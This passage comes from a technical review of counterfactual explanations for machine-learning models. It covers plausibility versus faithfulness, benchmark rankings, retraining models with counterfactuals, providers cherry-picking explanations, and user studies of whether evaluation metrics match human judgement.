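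The 20% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers measured plausibility with the formula that DANCE minimises. DANCE also ranked ahead of LUX, a method that returns only real records, on that measure. Real people often depart from the average relationship between two features, so a synthetic case that follows that relationship closely can score better than a real record.

The loss of sparsity can also be small. In a separate test on email marketing, experts supplied the graph and DANCE suggested improvements to campaigns with a poor predicted response. About 84% of its suggestions changed a single feature, most often the hour the email was sent. But it found a valid suggestion for only 65% of the campaigns.

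DANCE gives all its penalties equal weight by default. Bobek and colleagues first scale the penalties to similar ranges, which removes the problem of units, but whether a 0.1 improvement in plausibility is worth a 0.1 loss in sparsity remains a value judgement. To compare methods overall, they plot the reciprocal of each method's average rank on a radar chart and compare the areas, which depend on the order of the axes, as the paper acknowledges. With four scores, a method ranked first, first, fourth and fourth covers 56% more area than one ranked first, fourth, first and fourth.

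### Where the rankings reverse

*CEL* offers a broad and recent comparison. As of July 2026, no method led on every score. For methods that explain one case at a time, these were the leaders on classification tasks:

| Score | Leading methods |
| --- | --- |
| Proximity | CADEX, then PPCEF and CCHVAE |
| Fewest features changed | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX |
| Log density | PPCEF and CCHVAE |
| Closeness to the data, as summarised in the paper's conclusions | SACE |

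PPCEF is Wielopolski and colleagues' normalising-flow method, CCHVAE uses a variational autoencoder, and SACE is the benchmark's version of Keane and Smyth's case-based method. PPCEF and CCHVAE did well on both proximity and log density, so a better search can sometimes improve two scores at once. A method has to trade one score for the other only when it is already close to the best possible combination of the two.

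The last two rows appear to show different winners for the same property, probably because the conclusions use the local outlier factor while the other row uses a density model. PPCEF has an advantage on log density because it searches with a flow and the benchmark also scores the results with one. Two of the benchmark's authors helped create PPCEF.

The ranking of methods also changes with the task. On classification, Wachter's search found counterfactuals close to the original input, but they could fall in regions with little data. On regression, where the model predicts a number, it was faster and produced more plausible counterfactuals than the only other method tested.

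Failures can distort these comparisons. AReS, which looks for one set of rules for everybody, produced valid counterfactuals that were closer than those of the other methods, but on the Adult data only 17% of its counterfactuals were valid. As with the language models that made tiny edits, averaging only the successes makes a method that solves only the easy cases look better than it is.

*NICE* handles failures differently, by giving a method the worst rank whenever it finds no counterfactual. Its results contain a clear reversal between DiCE and the guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise. With the neural network, the average ranks were:

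| Plausibility score | DiCE | Guided search | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IM1 | 4.62 | 6.49 | DiCE |
| IM2 | 4.55 | 6.56 | DiCE |
| Reconstruction error | 6.61 | 5.86 | Guided search |
| Distance to 5 nearest records | 6.92 | 6.02 | Guided search |

The same reversal occurred with the random forest. Missing counterfactuals can't explain it, because each method's failures count equally on all four scores. The guided search loses on IM1 and IM2, which its creators introduced. The correlations between the plausibility rankings in this study ranged from 0.45 to 0.75, well below those between the proximity rankings. A researcher who wants a particular method to win therefore has more freedom in choosing a plausibility score than in choosing a distance.

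### When a realistic answer hides a fault

Keeping counterfactuals realistic can also leave a model's faults undetected. Suppose none of the bank's records has a negative debt, and its neural network happens to approve anyone who has one. An applicant who had overpaid a credit card by a few pounds could then get a loan. A method that stays close to the data would never suggest a negative debt. It would return something like A, which is valid and realistic, and the bank's developers would not learn of the fault.

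Altmeyer and colleagues describe a conflict between plausibility and faithfulness. Validity alone doesn't determine which of several counterfactuals best represents the model. In their example, three methods each alter an image of a handwritten 9 so that the same classifier labels it a 7. One result looks almost the same as the original, another looks like an adversarial example, and the third, from REVISE, looks much more like a 7. The classifier assigns high confidence to all three. REVISE searches with a separate variational autoencoder, so the realism of its image may come from the autoencoder rather than from anything the classifier has learned.

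Their definitions differ only in the distribution. A plausible counterfactual follows the true distribution of the target class, and a faithful one follows the distribution that the model has learned for that class. To sample from the learned distribution, they start from a random input and repeatedly adjust it:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y')+\epsilon_j r_j$$

E is the energy, defined as minus the model's raw score for the target class. Each step therefore moves the input towards a higher score, while the random noise r_j keeps the samples varied. If X̂ is the resulting set of samples, then

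$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x')=\frac{1}{|\hat X|}\sum_{a\in\hat X}d(x',a)$$

This is their implausibility score computed on the model's samples instead of real records, so it has the same weakness as any mean distance when the samples form separate groups.

The score from the bank's simple formula rises without limit as income and years in the job increase, so the samples would drift towards people with enormous incomes and centuries of service until the procedure ran out of steps. A formula can separate good applicants from bad ones without describing a typical good applicant. For such a model, a counterfactual would get a low unfaithfulness score mainly by having similarly extreme values.

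Their method, ECCCo, looks for counterfactuals with low energy:

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell(f(x'),y')+\lambda_1 d(x,x')+\lambda_2E_\theta(x'\mid y')+\lambda_3\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual ones for validity and proximity. The last, Ω, uses conformal prediction, a technique for determining from held-out records which labels are reasonable for an input. If both "approve" and "refuse" are reasonable, the model is uncertain, and Ω adds a penalty.

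These are results on Californian house prices for a group of ordinary neural networks and a group of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. Lower values are better.

| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | Wachter's search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
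| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter's search | 1.71 | 0.99 |

With the ordinary networks, ECCCo is the most faithful of the three methods but the least plausible, behind even Wachter's search. With the joint energy models, ECCCo and REVISE have almost the same faithfulness and plausibility scores. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals only if the model has learned a plausible representation of the data, and that an implausible result is a warning about the model.

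That reading is reasonable for the joint energy models, whose training gives the samples a clear meaning. It is less well supported for the ordinary networks. ECCCo reduces unfaithfulness there by only 9% compared with Wachter's search, and it minimises the same energy that produces the samples. The counterfactuals from all three methods are also much farther from the model's samples than from the real records, so even the most faithful one may not closely resemble the samples used to represent what the model has learned.

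### Changing the model instead

If the model is the source of unrealistic counterfactuals, its developers can try to correct it. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the model is still learning and use them as training material. Leaving out a term that keeps the energies small, the model's weights θ minimise

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\big[E_\theta(x^+\mid y')-E_\theta(x'\mid y')\big]+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\ell(f_\theta(x'_{\text{adv}}),y)$$

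The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, x⁺ is a real record from the target class and x′ is a finished counterfactual. The model learns to score x⁺ higher and x′ lower, until the counterfactuals start to resemble real records. The third term takes counterfactuals from early in the search, when the changes are tiny, and uses them as adversarial examples that should keep their original label.

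The method protects a feature such as age by ignoring any difference in age between the counterfactual and the real record. The model then has to rely more on features that people can change.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. Implausibility fell by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets and by 59% on an artificial dataset made up of two rings of points. On Adult, the mean distance to the records hardly changed. The models also became much harder to fool with adversarial examples.

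The share of valid counterfactuals often fell, from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on a dataset of credit card defaults. The researchers argue that a longer search would find more of them, and that losing easy but adversarial answers matters little. But the plausibility figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so on those two datasets they may leave out the hardest cases.

The paper says that more plausible counterfactuals are "inevitably more costly", but its results are mixed. With age protected, the average cost fell by 44% on the Californian housing data and by 66% on Give Me Some Credit, although plausibility improved on both. The average cost rose by 18% on the credit card data. These results are consistent with the cost inequality, which compares two searches on the same model, because retraining moves the decision boundary and can lower the cost of realistic changes.

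Retraining the model can also change who gets a loan. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a lender could misuse the method by making decisions depend on features that disadvantaged groups find harder to change. Retraining also doesn't help someone who wants to contest an earlier refusal, because the explanation for that refusal has to describe the old model.

### Cherry-picking

Each choice of score, weight and method gives whoever provides an explanation some control over which counterfactual is returned. In the loan example, a bank can make A, C or D the best answer by adjusting one weight. If it would rather not mention debt, it can set the weight to 0.7 and return A.

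Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking in relation to a procedure that the provider fixes before seeing the results. The procedure specifies the models, the methods that generate candidates, and a utility function u that ranks them. For an input x, these produce a set of admissible explanations, and

$$e\ \text{is cherry-picked if}\ \ \text{rank}_x(e)>1$$

Any explanation other than the top-ranked one therefore counts, whatever the motive. An outsider sees only the procedure the provider claims to have used.

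In their example of the woman with five valid counterfactuals, the explanation that keeps her gender the same wins under straight-line distance because it is closer to her, at 1.025 against 1.044. But they scale each numerical feature by its range among the woman and the five candidates. If the lender's software had found a sixth candidate aged between 30 and 35 with an income of €40,000, the range of incomes would have grown from €10,000 to €15,000. The explanation that changes her gender would then have won, at 1.020 against 1.022. A lender could therefore change which explanation wins without changing the formula, by adding or removing a candidate that nobody will see.

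Hinns and colleagues studied how well auditors could detect cherry-picked explanations with access to the full procedure for generating them, part of it, or only the explanations. Detection was very limited even with full access. Reasonable changes to the procedure often altered proximity, sparsity and plausibility more than cherry-picking did, so cherry-picking didn't stand out statistically. An auditor who reproduces an explanation learns only that the stated procedure can generate it, not that the provider chose that procedure in advance.

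They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cheating later. Such a procedure also needs a rule for breaking ties. If the bank promised only to give an explanation that changes as few features as possible, A, B and D would all qualify, and the bank could still choose whether to tell the applicant about income, debt or years in the job.

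## Whether the metrics agree with people

Keane and colleagues expected users to find neither of their two EEG counterfactuals plausible, but they had no user ratings to confirm this. They complained that nearly the whole field lacked such evidence. Of the 117 papers they surveyed in 2021, 36 included a user study, 25 tested a particular method on people, and only seven compared one method with another. Most of the others supported their plausibility claims with computed scores, often ones their methods were designed to do well on.

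Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that there had still been no serious computational and human benchmarking of the formulas that estimate how much effort a suggested change would take.

### Seven metrics and 167 raters

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether common metrics predict what people think of an explanation. Their three datasets covered edible and poisonous mushrooms, people in seven categories of body weight, and patients with or without heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's guided search, then picked 85 valid ones that covered the range of metric values.

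Each of 167 online participants rated 12 counterfactuals, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants saw the counterfactual next to the original, with the changes highlighted. They rated whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

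They compared the ratings with sparsity, proximity under L1 and five other metrics:

| Metric | What it computes |
| --- | --- |
| Closeness | Mean L1 distance to the five nearest training records |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | Product of the probabilities that two classifiers give to the target class |
| Trust score | How much nearer the counterfactual is to its own class than to any other |
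| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to the changed ones |

These are the correlations they reported:

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Main correlations with ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity: −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness: 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |
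| All three | 85 | Trust score: 0.307; all others between −0.1 and 0.1 |

Only the trust score correlated with overall quality across the datasets, and a correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. Its p-value of 0.004 would survive a correction for testing seven metrics, but not for testing all 42 pairs of metric and rating. The score is a ratio:

$$\text{trust}(x')=\frac{\text{mean distance to the 3 nearest records of the closest other class}}{\text{mean distance to the 3 nearest records of the predicted class}}$$

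With one neighbour instead of three, and the applicant's own record as the nearest refusal, D scores 3/3 = 1 and A scores 6/12 = 0.5. Even the best of the seven metrics therefore ranks D above A.

Diversity shows the clearest reversal, correlating negatively with people's ratings on the mushroom dataset and positively on the obesity dataset. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, and the obesity results as a preference for fuller explanations. These interpretations depend on the direction of the rating scale, which ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing the numbers. If they didn't, a negative correlation with the size of the changes means that people preferred larger changes, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. The printed averages look unreversed, since understandability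 has the lowest, at 1.87. Reversing the ratings would flip the signs of the correlations, but their strength would stay the same and the signs would still differ between datasets.

Closeness is the metric nearest to a test for matching records, but an exact match sets only one of its five distances to zero unless the data contain duplicates. Closeness had almost no correlation with overall quality across all 85 counterfactuals. The correlation was stronger on mushrooms, but this may partly reflect the size of the change, because closeness is measured against records of every class and so favours small edits.

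### Combining the metrics

Researchers often report several metrics together in the hope that each one measures something the others don't. Liedeker and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the ratings from each of the 127 combinations of the seven metrics, using five kinds of model. They measured success with R² on counterfactuals the models hadn't seen. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value is worse than that.

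The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five models. Random forests predicted satisfaction better on the heart data, where 95 of the 127 combinations of metrics had a positive R². The best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, and using more than four made the predictions worse. Some of that 0.33 is probably luck, because it is the best of 127 attempts on only 25 counterfactuals.

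The small samples also make the failures to find a relationship less informative. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, or an R² of 0.40 from all seven metrics together. Detecting an R² of 0.15 would have taken about 89 counterfactuals per dataset. Pooling the datasets makes weaker correlations easier to detect, but it can also cancel out real correlations that have opposite signs in different datasets.

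Individual raters agreed little with one another, and even the average ratings were only modestly reliable. If half the variation in those averages were noise, a metric that measured perceived quality perfectly would correlate with them at only about 0.71.

All 85 counterfactuals came from one method, which already favours typical members of the target class and found valid answers for only about half of the cases. Participants may have seen few of the bizarre counterfactuals that a plausibility score should catch. The participants were also members of the public, and a cardiologist might judge the heart patients differently. The results are good evidence against using any of these metrics as a general substitute for asking people, but they don't rule out weaker relationships between the metrics and people's judgements.

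### Choosing between two counterfactuals

Proximity matches people's judgments somewhat better when they have to choose between two counterfactuals. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals. Participants chose the closer one about 64% of the time and the sparser one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

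The researchers had picked pairs on which ordinary proximity disagreed with a version weighted by their own estimates of how hard each feature is to change. The weighted version predicted only 36% of the choices, worse than chance. The participants' comments suggest why. One would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less, although the researchers had weighted the job change as harder.

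In a second study, with 41 people, they estimated personal weights from each participant's choices. They also allowed for personal limits, since people often rejected a counterfactual because one change was simply too large. The resulting model predicted 84% of choices. Its distance is

$$\text{weighted proximity}=\sum_k w_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

where w is larger for features that this person finds harder to change. In the loan example, equal weights of 1 give 0.06 for A and 0.075 for D. For an applicant who finds a raise twice as hard to get as more time in the job, A rises to 0.12 and D becomes the nearer. This is close to the measure of real effort that Barocas and colleagues wanted. Like the unweighted distances, though, it can't detect what is wrong with D.

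Choudhury and colleagues also cite a result less favourable to proximity. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima found in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* that people's willingness to accept a suggested change did not correlate with its proximity or sparsity.

People sometimes prefer explanations that change more features. Keane and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred two or three changed features to one, and Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, mention another in which people seemed to prefer three or four. Keane and Smyth's limit of two changed features would exclude some of the explanations these people liked best.

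### Which qualities go with satisfaction

If the metrics miss what people value, researchers can ask people directly. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used CounterEval, a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on satisfaction and seven other qualities. In one scenario, participants read that they are a 31-year-old divorced woman who works 20 hours a week, and that they need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average.

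Feasibility and trust predicted satisfaction best. Each extra point on either six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, with the other ratings held constant. Completeness came next, at 0.17. All seven ratings together accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the five other than feasibility and trust still accounted for 58%.

Feasibility here meant whether someone could realistically make the changes, which is close to reachability. Trust meant believing that the changes would produce the stated result. That is largely a belief that the counterfactual is valid, but raters can misjudge validity.

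The 76% comes from predicting a person's ratings from other ratings by the same person, which may partly explain why it looks far better than anything Liedeker and colleagues achieved. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on everything. The researchers had also altered some scenarios to make their quality vary more, which makes strong correlations easier to find. A developer who wants to score a new method would still have to collect the seven ratings.

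In *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, Domnich (2025) describes fine-tuning language models to predict human ratings. Predicted ratings would be much cheaper to obtain, but they can't give a developer more information about realism than the human ratings would.

The case for tailoring explanations to different audiences is weaker than it looks. Domnich and colleagues report that people with medical backgrounds (p = 0.016) and people with machine learning experience (p = 0.030) had different rating patterns. But they tested six characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

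### Real records in a learning task

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested whether people learned better from native counterfactuals or from the closest ones. In a game, participants fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. One plant determined the growth rate, but only when the amounts of two others met certain conditions.

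The game had 12 rounds. After every second round, participants saw which diets would have worked better. One group saw the counterfactuals closest to their own choices. The other group, which the researchers called "plausible", saw only counterfactuals that were records from the training data. The researchers expected this second group to learn more.

The opposite happened, with the closest group's packs growing larger towards the end. The groups differed significantly in rounds 11 (p = 0.012) and 12 (p < 0.001), but not over the whole game. The paper describes its follow-up tests as corrected for multiple comparisons, but 0.012 matches an uncorrected test, and only round 12 would remain significant after a correction for 12 rounds. After excluding inattentive participants, the researchers had 40 people in the closest group and 34 in the group that saw records.

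Other measures showed no clear difference between the groups. Both correctly classified about three of the five plants as relevant or not, and they became faster at similar rates. Their ratings of whether the feedback had helped were also almost identical, averaging 3.70 in the closest group and 3.64 in the other, so a survey alone would not have revealed the difference in performance.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people may find a counterfactual more plausible when it resembles what they actually did, or that larger differences are harder to process. The second explanation fits C, which includes an irrelevant difference in age.

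Restricting counterfactuals to real records had little chance to help in this game. Every combination of leaves was possible, so a closest counterfactual outside the training records was just as realistic as one inside them. The researchers had also deliberately thinned out the data, so at least two thirds of the combinations were missing from those records. The experiment therefore measures what people lose when a method may use only records and this restriction excludes nothing impossible. With loan applicants, the restriction would at least exclude D.

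### Counterfactuals that people make themselves

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) had people draw their own counterfactuals instead of judging computed ones. In the main experiment, 42 students edited 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread, to help it label them correctly. Five other students did the same with 30 misread doodles. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, for example, people added rotor blades.

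People changed the images much more than most of the algorithms did. Half of the students who worked on digits were told to make the smallest changes possible. Their edits were smaller than the other students' but still larger than those of the algorithms designed to make small changes. The images edited by people were also more similar to typical members of the correct class. The network gave the students' digits an average probability of 0.94 for that class, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' digits.

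If the human images are the standard, a good plausibility score should put them first. These are the results for two of the scores. Lower is better for IM1, while the version of LOF used here is better when higher:

| Source of images | IM1, digits | LOF, digits | IM1, doodles | LOF, doodles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter's search | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| CEM | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
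| Guided search | 1.01 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 0.06 |
| REVISE | 1.04 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.98 | 0.06 | 1.02 | 0.05 |

The human images come first in only one of the four columns. On digits, IM1 puts REVISE last and LOF puts it first.

However, the human images are a doubtful standard. The students couldn't see where the network's decision boundary was, so a large edit was the safest way to cross it. Their task was also to correct a picture, which isn't quite the same as explaining the network's mistake. A tiny edit that changes the label may better explain why the network failed. The researchers also averaged everyone's edits to each image before scoring them, which removes individual quirks and could make the result look more typical of its class. The study shows how people edit images but not which explanations they prefer, because nobody rated the computed images.

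### Ratings and performance

Ratings can't directly measure faithfulness. Suppose two banks use different models and both tell our applicant that an income of 34 would have been enough. This is true at only one of the banks. The other bank's model would still reject the application. The applicant reads the same sentence from both banks, so has no reason to rate the two explanations differently.

Ratings can reflect realism only as far as the raters know the subject. Many people would notice a 19-year-old with four years in the same job if they looked at both numbers. Fewer would notice an impossible combination of heart measurements. A perfect measure of realism could therefore correlate weakly with ratings, and a strong correlation wouldn't prove that a metric measures realism.

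People can also be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them. Keane and colleagues mention research showing that explanations that leave out sensitive features, such as gender and race, can mislead people into trusting a model more. A lender might get better ratings by hiding the role of gender in a refusal.

Warren and colleagues compared ratings with performance directly. They gave 127 people a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. In the first 40 cases, participants guessed the app's answer and then saw the correct one. One group also received a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another received a cause, such as that John was over because he drank four units. The control group saw only the outcome. All three groups then predicted 40 new cases without help. The table shows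 accuracy over both phases and total scores on two questionnaires:

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

People were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations and trusted them more, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not significant. Counterfactuals improved accuracy by about two cases in 40 compared with no explanation. The causal group gave the lowest ratings, even though its accuracy was, if anything, slightly better than that of the group with no explanation.

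Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of an app that advised on insulin doses. People who received rule-based explanations felt that they understood the system better, but they were no better at predicting the correct dose and tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong. By contrast, Domnich and colleagues cite a study in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of an AI's decisions without reliably increasing their trust in it.

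Performance is the better measure when the purpose is to help someone understand a model. Simulatability gain also measures performance, but with a language model in place of the human participant. Good performance doesn't require realism either. Although D is unrealistic, an applicant would correctly learn from it that the loan model gives six points for three more years in the job.
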